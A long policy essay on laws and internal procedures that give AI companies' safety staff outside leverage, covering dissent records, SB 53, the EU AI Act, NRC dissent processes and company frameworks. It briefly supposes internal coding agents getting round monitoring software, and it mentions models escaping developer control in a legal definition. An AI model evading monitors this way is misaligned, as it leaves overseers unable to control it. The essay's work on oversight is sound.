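# Legal designs that give AI companies' internal safety staff leverage from outside

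## What gives a safety finding force outside the company

Internal safety staff at companies that build the most capable AI models test those models, estimate the harm they could do, and advise on whether they are safe enough to use or release, but management makes the decision. Since 2025 the European Union and California have placed an assessment duty on such companies, which is a legal obligation to evaluate the risks of an AI model and document the result. The duty more or less guarantees that somebody does the evaluation, but it does not settle what happens when the results are bad and management wants to go ahead anyway. A safety conclusion or recommendation that management decides not to follow is an overruled finding, and an assessment duty on its own creates few consequences for overruling one.

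Take an invented case. A week before a launch, a developer's safety team finds that the new model gives usable help with one step in making a pathogen, and that the filter meant to block such requests fails about one time in twenty. The team recommends a three-month delay. The executives read the memo, judge the risk tolerable and launch on schedule. The company publishes a summary of its tests, accurate as far as it goes, which leaves out the recommendation. No regulator, customer or journalist ever hears of the memo. (The case more or less has to be invented, since a real one that stayed secret would leave nothing to cite.)

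Internal discussions of risk are easier to trace in government agencies. In February 2005 the US State Department proposed a passport with a chip that scanners could read by radio. People inside the department had been discussing the danger of "skimming", or reading a chip without its owner's knowledge, since at least January 2003. Yet the department's published privacy assessment did not mention radio chips, and the department ordered no tests of the weakness until several months after finishing the assessment. *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2008) reports that the early discussions came to light only through a request under the Freedom of Information Act, the US law that lets anyone ask for government records. By the time the final rule appeared, outsiders had criticised the plan heavily. The department added shielding material to the cover,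 a locking code and encryption, and the passport came out a year late.

That late and costly correction shows how outsiders can change a decision once they can see it. Outside leverage here means the extra harm a company expects from ignoring a staff finding because someone outside may see it and act. Because leverage depends on what the company expects, it works before the decision is made, when someone in a meeting says that this will look terrible if it comes out.

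### Where the idea comes from

The classic account is Serge Taylor's *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), a study of how two US agencies, the Army Corps of Engineers and the Forest Service, responded to the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1969. NEPA requires a federal agency to write an environmental impact statement before taking an action that significantly affects the environment, but does not require it to choose the cleaner option. Taylor argued that the environmental analysts inside these agencies still gained influence, because outsiders could read their work, criticise it and sue over it.

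The mechanism works partly inside the organisation and partly outside it. Legal Planet's *Can NEPA change agency decisionmaking?* (2025) illustrates the internal part with an agency of civil engineers who build dams. The agency must now study what dams do to fish, so it hires fisheries scientists, who probably care about fish, and their presence shifts the agency's priorities. These scientists have no veto, but their findings go into a document that will be released outside the agency, so a manager who dismisses the chapter on fish takes a legal risk as well as an environmental one. Taylor's conditions for an effective environmental unit, as Bamberger and Mulligan summarise them, combine internal and external factors: the unit's commitment, its autonomy, the clarity of its goals, and outside support for its efforts.

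The early history of NEPA suggests that outside pressure did a lot to make agencies comply. Congress wrote no oversight into the statute, apparently assuming that agencies would carry out the law by themselves, and many resisted. Then a presidential order strengthened the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body, which issued three increasingly detailed sets of guidelines. Courts began to halt projects whose impact statements fell short, causing considerable delay, expense and bad publicity. Bamberger and Mulligan report that agency employees credit this oversight with changing their agencies. According to the Environmental Law Institute's *Judging NEPA*, enforcement comes almost entirely from lawsuits by citizens and watchdog groups.

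These suits are a closer precedent for AI assessment duties than they might seem, because their leverage depended entirely on the quality of the analysis. A court can send an agency back to do a better analysis, but, as Doremus (2011) points out in *Through Another's Eyes*, the Supreme Court has held that NEPA does not let judges second-guess the trade-off the agency then makes. Karkkainen complains in *Toward a smarter NEPA* that agencies responded to the threat of litigation by substituting quantity for quality, producing large, expensive and uninformative documents.

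This doesn't show that outside pressure did everything, because the hiring and the lawsuits came in the same years and their effects are hard to separate. Agencies could also respond in a way that needed no reader, by redesigning a project so that its impacts stayed below the level that triggers a full statement. This sometimes helped the environment and sometimes meant abandoning useful work, such as clearing forests to reduce fire risk. The history also comes from the law's earlier decades, and The Regulatory Review's *A Lack Of Coordination Threatens Environmental Policy* (2025) judges that NEPA had changed more in the preceding year than perhaps at any other time.

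### Two departments, one chip

Bamberger and Mulligan offer a cleaner comparison, between two departments with the same legal duty and similar technology. A 2002 law, roughly modelled on NEPA, requires federal agencies to write a privacy impact assessment before they buy or build a system that holds personal information. At about the time the State Department was planning its passport, the Department of Homeland Security was planning to put radio chips in the entry and exit forms of foreign visitors. Congress, the White House and the courts did not watch either project very closely. The State Department's assessment was under two pages long. Homeland Security wrote two assessments, of eight and thirty-three pages, which set out the system's design, the threats to privacy and the measures against each threat. It then revised its plans after meeting critics.

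Bamberger and Mulligan trace the difference to three things. First, Congress had created the post of chief privacy officer at Homeland Security by statute, and the officer, Nuala O'Connor Kelly, reported directly to the department's head. Second, Kelly hired specialists from several disciplines and placed privacy staff inside the operating units. Third, Kelly found little outside oversight, so she helped create a committee of outside experts that met quarterly, set its own agenda and called officials in to explain their projects.

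The law requiring Kelly to report to Congress was ambiguously worded. Kelly read it as a right to report without editing by the department or the White House, and spoke to Congress, the press and the public even when the news was bad for the department. Bamberger and Mulligan describe this outside channel as both a threat and an invitation to oversight, and they think it strengthened the privacy office's standing within the department. At the State Department, by contrast, responsibility for privacy fell to an assistant secretary with many other duties, and the post was later vacant for over a year.

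This comparison covers only two cases, and Bamberger and Mulligan call their analysis preliminary. Homeland Security was also a new department with few settled habits, and its secretary supported the privacy office. Either fact could explain much of the result. The department's wider record was poor. Government figures for fiscal year 2006 show that it had no compliant assessment for 76 percent of the systems that needed one, although the State Department reported assessments for 151 percent of its systems, which suggests the figures are unreliable. When Kelly left, the post was vacant for ten months, a new policy office drew authority away from it, and the eventual successor used the office's powers less forcefully. The comparison therefore supports a fairly modest claim, that a determined insider with a protected line to the outside can make an assessment duty effective while that person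 remains in the post.

### What a private AI company lacks

Frontier AI companies often have safety experts, some of whom work close to the engineers, but they mostly lack the outside connections that gave such experts influence in federal agencies. Freedom of information laws don't cover the companies' internal memos, and the companies don't have to publish draft decisions for comment. No statute lets a company's head of safety report to the legislature without the chief executive being able to edit the report. Environmental groups could sue under NEPA over an inadequate environmental impact statement, and privacy advocates eventually went to court as well. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) sued the Department of Homeland Security in 2011 and obtained an assessment and related records, according to EPIC's *Privacy Impact Assessments*. By contrast, California's frontier AI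 law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, lets only the state's Attorney General sue for penalties when a developer violates its assessment and publication duties.

Selbst (2021), in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, argues that the profit motive and the wish to avoid liability will shape how firms carry out any assessment duty, and that regulators depend on firms' cooperation because the firms hold the knowledge. Selbst therefore has less hope that assessments will lead firms to change their plans early, and more hope that they will produce documentation that can inform later policy. That seems right, but policymakers will learn much less from the documentation if it omits the findings that firms overruled.

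Public agencies have no profit motive, but Biber (2009) concludes in *Too Many Things to Do* that they still neglect a goal when it interferes with their main one and outsiders cannot easily measure or monitor it. Safety at an AI company fits that description well. Everyone can see a missed launch date, but when no disaster happens, people cannot tell whether safety work prevented one or none would have happened anyway.

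### A simple model of the decision to overrule

A small piece of arithmetic helps to keep the various legal proposals apart. Suppose management stands to gain an amount *G* by going ahead against its staff's advice. It proceeds if

*G* > *r* × *v* × *a* × *C*

where *r* is the chance that a record of the finding exists, *v* the chance that an outsider sees a finding that is on record, *a* the chance that an outsider who has seen it acts, and *C* the cost that this action then imposes on the company. The right-hand side is the outside leverage.

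Here is an example with invented numbers. Launching now instead of in three months is worth 40 million dollars. There is a 50% chance that anyone writes the finding down (*r* = 0.5), a 10% chance that an outsider sees the record (*v* = 0.1), and a 20% chance that the outsider acts on it (*a* = 0.2). That action would cost the company 500 million dollars. The combined probability is 1%, so the expected cost is 5 million dollars. This is far less than the 40 million gained by launching now, so management proceeds.

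Harsher punishment is a surprisingly weak way to change the company's decision, because *C* would have to pass 4 billion dollars. Guaranteeing that a record exists only doubles the expected cost, to 10 million. Guaranteeing that an outsider who sees the record acts on it raises the cost to 25 million, and guaranteeing that an outsider sees it raises the cost to 50 million, which makes the delay cheaper. None of these guarantees is realistic, but moderate improvements to all three probabilities do better than any one of them. With *r* at 0.9, *v* at 0.4 and *a* at 0.5, the expected cost is 90 million dollars. If any one term is close to zero, though, the others hardly matter.

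The Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, which killed eleven people and released nearly five million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico, illustrates a low *a*. The agency that approved the drilling had badly misjudged the likelihood and consequences of a blowout. Several outside bodies reviewed its environmental analysis, and none raised the alarm. Doremus blames the conditions of the review, in which reviewers did not understand how much their task mattered, could not focus on the important parts, and lacked the right expertise. The parallel is imperfect, because the agency's analysis was itself wrong and contained no buried warning for the reviewers to find. A plain statement that a named risk had led staff to advise against drilling would presumably have been harder to miss. Still, the case suggests that disclosure alone is not enough.

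The model probably overstates how freely management ignores its safety staff, because it leaves out other reasons not to overrule them. Some executives would hold back a launch out of conscience, even with no outsider watching. Rumours can damage a company's reputation among researchers without any formal act by anyone. Staff can also resign, which does serious harm when few people can do their jobs. The model's assumption that an unrecorded finding is invisible to outsiders is also slightly too strong, since an employee can describe a meeting from memory, although the company can then deny it.

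The formula also omits two drawbacks of leverage. It has no term for whether the staff are right, and leverage makes a false alarm just as hard to overrule as a correct warning. Colleagues may also tell a safety team less if outsiders listen to it. Similarly, Bamberger and Mulligan note that the more independent a privacy office becomes, the harder it is to integrate it into the teams whose decisions it wants to influence.

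Four legal designs are meant to raise the right-hand side. Giving a regulator access to records of internal disagreement raises *v* for only one reader, but that reader has powers to act. Publishing overruled findings raises *v* for everyone, including many people who can do nothing about them. Giving plaintiffs a right to demand safety documents in lawsuits mainly affects *C*, usually after harm has occurred. Anonymous reporting to authorities raises *v* in exactly the cases where the company would prefer to keep it at zero. The terms are not independent, since staff who expect a hostile reader may stop writing things down.

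### The laws and bills in December 2026

| Law or bill | Status | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose AI models | Duties apply since 2 August 2025 and the AI Office can enforce them since 2 August 2026; models on the market before August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 | Providers of general-purpose AI models, with added duties for models that pose systemic risk |
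| California, SB 53 | Signed 29 September 2025; in force since 1 January 2026 | Frontier developers, with most duties falling on large frontier developers |
| New York and Illinois laws | Adopted after SB 53 | Frontier AI, in frameworks similar to SB 53 |
| Federal bills of 2025 and 2026 | Pending | No developer as yet |

The AI Office is the European Commission body that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Act's better-known rules on "high-risk" uses of AI are separate, and the EU has postponed the main ones to December 2027 and August 2028. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as the inspiration for the New York and Illinois legislation. SB 53 follows an approach that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) had recommended a few months earlier, in which companies manage their own risks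 and outsiders get some means of checking. The report named whistleblower protection, third-party assessment and public disclosure as key instruments of transparency.

Under California's definitions, a frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting both the original training run and later fine-tuning. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers have to publish a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model, and send summaries of the risks from internal use to the Office of Emergency Services (OES), a state agency.

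Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than one billion dollars in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or escaping the control of its developer or user. The pathogen memo in the invented case would probably qualify. A finding that a chatbot deepens the delusions of vulnerable users would not qualify, however many users were affected, because the harm happens to one person at a time.

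For *C*, the Californian and European penalties differ widely. California caps the penalty for a large frontier developer at one million dollars per violation. The violations are failing to publish or submit a required document, making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or compliance, failing to report a serious incident, and breaking the company's own framework. Overruling the safety staff is not a violation unless it breaks the framework. To cancel out the hypothetical gain of 40 million dollars, the Attorney General would have to prove forty separate violations and win the maximum penalty for each.

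The maximum European fine is 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a publication of the law firm Wilson Sonsini. For a company with a turnover of 20 billion euros, that is 600 million. The AI Office can also demand documents and, in serious cases, ask a provider to withdraw a model from the market. But it has said it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers only for concerns those don't resolve. Under the European rules, a company that overrules a finding therefore faces a large *C* but, for now, a rather uncertain *a*.

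## Requiring companies to record internal disagreement

A finding that nobody wrote down cannot lead to a fine or lawsuit. A dissent record is a document that preserves a staff member's disagreement with a safety decision, ideally with management's reply. In the simple model of overruling, requiring companies to keep these records raises *r*, the chance that a record of the finding exists, but does little by itself to change the other terms. It takes little work, though, since somebody could write up the pathogen memo as a dissent record in an afternoon.

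### What current law makes developers write

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework covering ten topics, listed in Business and Professions Code section 22757.12. These include the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the company's safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the risks of using its own models internally. Two of the topics come close to covering internal dissent. The company must describe how it reviews its assessments "as part of the decision to deploy" a model, and how its internal governance ensures that staff carry out these processes. But it only has to describe its approach, so a company whose chief executive reads the assessment and decides can comply by saying so.

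The risk summaries that accompany a release must also give the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps the developer took under its framework. The section does not require a developer to record that a staff member disagreed, or why management went ahead anyway. The retention rule only requires a developer that redacts a published document to keep the unredacted text for five years. The pathogen memo never went into a published document, so this rule would not stop the company from deleting it.

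Two other provisions might help a little. The first bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a company announces that its safety team reviewed the model but omits that the team advised against release, the Attorney General could argue that the announcement is misleading. The case would probably be hard to win, because the law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

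The other is the duty to comply with the framework. A developer that promised in its framework to keep dissent records would break the law if it didn't keep them. It could drop the promise later, but it would have to publish the change and justify it within 30 days. California could therefore get dissent records without a new statute if companies chose to promise them, but the same duty gives cautious companies a reason to promise as little as possible. Outsiders do check these promises. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control.

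The European rules come closer to requiring companies to record internal disagreement. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a voluntary way for providers to meet the AI Act's duties. Under its safety chapter, a provider sends the AI Office a model report that explains why the model's risks are acceptable and names the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The report also describes how the provider decided to go ahead, including whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. The provider keeps track of the key decisions in its risk assessment so that it can show them to the AI Office on request. The chapter treats staff's ability to challenge risk decisions as one sign of a healthy culture.

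None of this expressly requires a provider to record dissent or its reasons for overruling it. The Code comes closer than SB 53 because, in the pathogen case, an honest account of how the company decided to launch would be awkward to write without mentioning the recommended delay. But a careful lawyer could still leave the delay out truthfully by writing, "Leadership approved the release after considering the evaluation results and the advice of safety staff." The Code specifically covers the influence of outside evaluators but has no matching provision for the company's own.

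A developer that wanted to go further could add a clause on dissent records to its safety framework. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that the evaluation nonprofit METR based mainly on the Code and secondarily on SB 53, has a part on risk responsibility with a heading on healthy risk culture, where such a clause would fit.

### Laws and bills that ask for reasons

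European data protection law already has something like the missing rule. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation to write an impact assessment before processing personal data in a way likely to put people's rights at high risk. Many organisations must also appoint a data protection officer, an internal adviser who reports to the highest level of management and whom the organisation may not dismiss or penalise for doing the job. Under Article 35(2), the organisation must seek this officer's advice on the assessment.

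The regulation does not say what an organisation must do if it rejects the advice. In its 2017 guidelines on data protection officers, the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of Europe's data protection authorities, asked organisations to justify in the written assessment why they did not follow the advice. The officer can advise against going ahead with the processing at all, so an organisation may have to explain in writing why it went ahead anyway.

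This design is neat because it puts the objection and the answer in the same document as the assessment. It has two weaknesses as a model for AI safety. The demand for reasons comes from guidelines, which have less force than the regulation itself. The design also covers only one official's advice, so an engineer's disagreement with the data protection officer is not recorded, and because that officer's subject is personal data, the pathogen finding would fall outside it.

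The US Algorithmic Accountability Act would have been broader. Versions were introduced in Congress in 2022 and 2023, but neither became law. The bill would have required companies that use automated systems for critical decisions about people, such as those on jobs, loans and housing, to assess the systems' effects. As part of the assessment, a company would have had to consult outsiders and its own staff, including ethics teams. It would then have had to document which recommendations changed the system, which ones it did not use, and why. Few American proposals come as close to a general duty to record overruled findings, and this requirement took up part of one sentence in a long bill. Like the GDPR, however, the bill targets different harms from those in SB 53.

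### How the US nuclear regulator handles dissent

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US agency that licenses reactors, has the longest experience with recording internal disagreement. Staff who disagree are supposed to try informal discussion first. If that fails, an NRC directive offers them an open-door policy for talking to managers and two formal procedures, one mainly for documents still in draft and one for decisions the agency has already made.

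The agency introduced its procedure for objecting to drafts, called non-concurrence, in November 2006. Before the agency issues an important document, the people who wrote or reviewed it sign to show that they concur. Someone who disagrees can refuse to sign and fill in a form instead. In Section A, the employee identifies the document and explains the objection. The employee's supervisor can add views in Section B. In Section C, the agency states its official position on the facts and issues and explains its final decision. The form then records whether the employee now concurs.

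Presumably, the employee often still disagrees. NRC's *Non-Concurrence Process* (2025), a form from April 2025, records that the employee "Continued to non-concur", and the agency cleared the whole record for public release. According to a note on the form, Sections A and B hold personal opinions and only Section C is the agency's position. This disclaimer lets the agency preserve an employee's exact words without endorsing them.

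The other procedure, the differing professional opinion, is slower and more formal. The employee submits a written opinion, and a panel studies it and reports to a senior manager, who decides. According to NRC (2014), staff had filed 28 of these opinions since 2004, or two to three a year. The agency had decided 24, one had been withdrawn, and three were still open. Non-concurrences are more common, but there were apparently no more than 25 a year from 2007 to 2019, since the scale of an NRC chart covering those years ends at 25.

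These counts show that the agency usually answers, but not how often it changed course, which matters more. A case at the Palo Verde power station in Arizona gives some idea of how hard it is to change the agency's decision. One of a reactor's two emergency diesel generators exploded during a test. The licence allowed the reactor to run for up to 10 days with one generator, but repairs would take far longer, so the owner asked for 21 days and then for 62. The agency approved, and at least one of its staff filed a differing opinion. Lochbaum (2017) criticises the outcome in *NRC's Decision Making*, subtitled "18 Reasons Why You Are Right, but Wrong". An objection to a 62-day permission has to be answered within weeks to make any difference to the reactor.

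To speed up the process, the NRC's July 2023 directive introduced a rapid resolution process and new targets for timeliness (NRC, 2023). The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a group that promotes advanced reactors, wants the agency to go further by settling disputes before they escalate and scaling its responses to the safety significance of the issue. Faster handling would help a dissenter at a plant like Palo Verde. It would also suit companies waiting for licences, and an "off-ramp" for settling disputes early could become a way to ease people out of the process.

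The agency's 2014 figures on trust come from its own survey, in which 15 percent of employees said they would be unwilling to file a differing professional opinion. The agency found that number encouraging, but with several thousand staff it would amount to hundreds of people, compared with two or three filings a year. Most of the unwilling will never have anything to file, but the employee with the most serious objection may also have the most to lose. The agency has returned to the problem several times. After the inspector general critically reviewed the programme in 2000, an NRC panel interviewed managers, dissenters and members of earlier review panels. A later NRC project set out to improve both procedures.

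Unlike an AI company's employees, NRC staff work for a public regulator and have civil service protections, and their managers don't have to give up a product launch to act on an objection. I expect a company's staff would be less willing to file objections, and its managers slower to act on them.

### Who can overrule a safety reviewer at an AI company

OpenAI has published its rules in enough detail to follow the pathogen memo through them. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, testers put their results into a capabilities report, along with any observations that affect how to read them. A second report covers the safeguards, how well they work and what risk remains. Both go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of staff appointed by the company's leadership for one-year terms. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient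 and recommend changes. Its chair settles any disagreement among the members.

The recommendation then goes to the chief executive or a delegate, who makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

OpenAI promises to document the reports to the group and the group's decision and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation. The pathogen memo would therefore be on record if the group adopted it. If the group's chair rejected it, the recorded reasoning might not mention the objection. If the group backed the delay and the chief executive overruled it, the framework does not expressly require a written reply to the group. OpenAI says it will publish its reasoning for major deployment decisions, but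 it can summarise or redact that reasoning, and it can easily give reasons for releasing a model without mentioning who disagreed. Employees can report suspected violations of the framework through a separate channel, but this is little help here because overruling the group is not a violation.

OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy SB 53 and the European Code. The framework adds a promise to document why a model's risks are acceptable, "as informed by" the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. The promise is presumably enforceable in California because this is OpenAI's official framework there, but it doesn't oblige anyone to explain a departure from the group's advice.

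*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising its Preparedness Framework. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The eventual goal is a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about a system's risk, although the company calls this an "aspirational north star". A safety case could easily hide dissent, since the people writing it are usually trying to show that the system is safe enough. Requiring them to include and answer the strongest objection from staff could make it a good place to record dissent.

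In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* introduced safety reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, the Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions at each stage, and a board committee oversees them. Under a rule described in the same report, any employee can propose that the company disclose an incident, and the group decides when people disagree. OpenAI therefore has a formal way to handle disputes over disclosing incidents, which it could extend to disputes over releasing a model.

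Anthropic divided the power differently. Under the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision together, so a safety official did more than advise. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other high-risk industries. Risk governance was one of the four dimensions they scored.

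Rules for recording disagreement also depend on staff being willing to use them. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (October 2026), Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. They said they had acted within the company's norms, and they asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. This is one side of a disputed dismissal, and the three do not say they were punished for a dissenting safety finding. But if staff can't tell which conduct will get them dismissed, few will want to sign a form that contradicts the chief executive.

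| Rule | Does it put staff dissent on record? | Does it require reasons for overruling? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Not expressly | Only reasons for accepting the risk |
| GDPR and its guidelines | Yes, for the data protection officer's advice | Yes, under the guidelines |
| Algorithmic Accountability Act bills | Yes, for recommendations from people consulted | Yes, but Congress did not pass them |
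| NRC non-concurrence | Yes, in the employee's words | Yes |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | Only the advisory group's decision and reasoning | Not expressly |

### What a good record would contain

The staff member who disagrees should write the entry. A committee secretary will tend to soften the disagreement, and a manager who has just rejected the advice is poorly placed to summarise it. The NRC form shows that an organisation can keep the original wording and put its own position next to it. Keeping the original wording is a problem when the finding itself is dangerous, such as the details of a pathogen. California's redaction rule offers a workable solution, which is to remove the sensitive part from the copy that circulates, state what kind of material is missing and why, and keep the full text.

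A recording requirement also has to define which disagreements count. Recording every sceptical comment made in a meeting would produce too many entries for anyone to read, but if only formal recommendations counted, managers could ask teams not to make any. The requirement could reasonably apply whenever any member of the internal safety staff states in writing that a catastrophic risk calls for delaying, restricting or changing a release, and management decides otherwise.

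Management should reply before the release, because a later reply would mostly serve to justify the decision. An exception makes sense for urgent releases that fix a safety problem, with a reply due within perhaps five working days. SB 53's five-year retention period is a natural minimum, but a model can stay in use for longer than that. The Algorithmic Accountability Act bills took a better approach, requiring companies to keep records for three years after they stop using the system.

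Later edits to an entry are technically easy to detect. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one letter of the file produces a different code. The company could send an outside auditor the hash of each entry on the day the entry closes, without sending the entry itself. Anyone who later obtained the entry could recompute the hash and check that it matched. Hashes can't be used to detect an entry that was never written, or one that the company deleted before sending its hash, so entries should also be numbered consecutively from the moment a staff member opens them.

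For the invented pathogen case, an entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and date | 041, opened 3 March |
| Decision | Release the model on 10 March |
| Tester's finding | The model gives usable help with one step in making a pathogen. The filter let through 11 of 220 test requests. |
| Recommendation | Delay release by three months and rebuild the filter. |
| Tester's uncertainty | I am confident about the filter. I am less sure how much the help would matter to a novice. |
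| Chief executive's reply, 6 March | We accept this failure rate for now. Account checks will stop people from making repeated attempts. We will reconsider if more than 1 in 100 blocked users gets through on a new account. |
| Tester's response, 7 March | I still disagree. Nobody has tested the account checks. |
| Next review | 10 April, with results for the account checks |

The last three rows matter most. In them, the chief executive has to base the decision on a testable claim, and the tester can point out that nobody has tested it. An outsider with no knowledge of biology could read this entry and know what to ask next. For the same reason, a company's lawyers might prefer that no such record exist.

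### Whether the form becomes a formality

People who have worked in large organisations will suspect that a recording requirement would become a formality. Managers would paste in a sentence saying they had carefully considered the concern, and staff would file entries to protect themselves.

Some of the best evidence for the worry that required records can become a formality comes from surgery. Haynes and colleagues reported in 2009 that deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent of patients after eight hospitals around the world adopted a safety checklist. Ontario later required its hospitals to report publicly on their use of such checklists. In 2014, Urbach and colleagues reported that deaths at 101 of these hospitals had gone from 0.71 to 0.65 percent, a change small enough to be due to chance, although the hospitals reported very high compliance. There are other possible explanations, including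 a lower initial death rate, but the result is a reason not to treat completed forms as proof that anyone thought about them. Karkkainen's criticism of bulky environmental statements supports a similar conclusion.

The NRC receives two or three differing opinions a year, and apparently no more than about 25 non-concurrences, so defensive paperwork has not overwhelmed it. A voluntary procedure that puts the dissenter's name on a contested document seems more likely to be used too little than too much. Boilerplate is more likely in managers' replies, since managers must respond even when they have nothing convincing to say.

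One remedy is to borrow a rule from the European Code, which requires a provider to name the conditions that would undermine its reasons for accepting a risk. If managers had to do the same in each reply to a dissent, they could not answer only that "we have considered the concern." A manager could still choose a condition that will never occur, but the record would show that poor choice next to the objection.

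## Giving regulators access to internal disagreement

The invented dissent record ends with a tester's complaint that nobody has tested the account checks. If the entry stays in the company's files, the chief executive can ignore the complaint without any added consequence, but a regulator who read it could ask for the test.

Regulators can learn of internal disagreement from a summary the company writes, from documents they demand, or from an outside evaluator who reads documents inside the company. The most important difference is who picks the material. The company decides what goes into its own summary, while a regulator can choose which documents to demand but has to know what to ask for. An evaluator working inside the company can find things that nobody outside would have thought to request, but only within the access the company has agreed to.

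### Summaries that the company writes

Under SB 53, large frontier developers must send OES summaries of internal-use risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and explain to OES in writing. Internal use means the company's own use of its models, such as to write code or run experiments. The pathogen memo concerned a public release, so it would not belong in these summaries.

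A summary can also leave out a finding about internal use. Suppose a safety team reports that coding agents inside the company have twice got round the monitoring software, and recommends cutting their access to the servers that hold the model. Management refuses because this would slow research. The next summary could truthfully read, "We assessed the risk from internal agents, identified some gaps in monitoring and judged the overall risk to be low." This omits the refused recommendation and the fact that the people who found the gaps disagreed that the risk was low.

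A summary can lose information without anyone lying. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of 2. In the private version, its central estimate was just under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR, which had read the private version, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold.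 Someone with only the public version would have had trouble reaching that second conclusion.

OES can do little with a summary. SB 53 requires it to restrict the summaries to staff who need to know and to review reports of serious incidents, but does not require it to review the summaries. The law also gives OES no right to the assessment behind a summary. The Attorney General has general powers to subpoena documents in an investigation, and can seek a penalty for a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. But someone at OES would first have to suspect that a bland summary left out something important.

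Even a candid summary might not lead to action. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no emergency response if officials learn that a catastrophe is imminent. The advocacy group wanted any federal law to let government experts plan for such a case and to give them legal authority to act. In the simple model, SB 53's summaries slightly raise *v*, the chance that an outsider sees the finding, but *a*, the chance that the outsider acts on it, is low.

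### Documents that the regulator demands

The AI Act gives the European Commission much stronger tools, which it uses through the AI Office. The tools come in a sequence, and the Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before each of the first three steps.

| Provision | What the Commission can do | What it could mean for the pathogen memo |
|---|---|---|
| Article 91 | Request the documentation the Act requires, and any additional information necessary to assess compliance | A well-worded request would reach the memo |
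| Article 92 | Evaluate the model, itself or through independent experts, with access that can extend to source code | Experts could test the filter themselves |
| Article 93 | Request compliance or risk reduction, or the restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model | The company might have to rebuild the filter |
| Article 101 | Fine a provider that breaks its duties, ignores a request or measure, refuses access, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | Holding back the memo could itself lead to a fine |

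Each step has conditions. A request under Article 91 must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required and set a deadline. The Office can conduct an evaluation under Article 92 only if the documents were not enough to judge compliance or if it is investigating systemic risk, for example after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can request risk reduction under Article 93 only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. The memo alone would not be enough to make the company rebuild its filter, but it would give the Office a good reason to start testing.

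Article 91 does not mention drafts, chat messages or dissent records, so whether it covers them depends on the phrase "additional information". There is a strong case that it covers the pathogen memo. The Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate that risk, and a memo in which the company's own testers call the mitigation inadequate is directly relevant to whether the provider did so. A dissent record attached to the release decision would be equally relevant. A request for casual messages would be harder to justify, because the Office would have to explain why it needed them in addition to the formal record.

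European antitrust law offers a guide because the Commission's power to request information under it also depends on necessity. When the Commission investigated Facebook, it demanded internal documents that matched long lists of search terms. The company complained that ordinary phrases such as "big question" and "not good for us" would capture large amounts of irrelevant material. The EU's General Court rejected its challenge in 2023, after the Commission had agreed to a special procedure for sensitive personal documents, but the company appealed. An AI company would presumably have trouble arguing that a search of its safety team's release advice was broader than the Facebook request.

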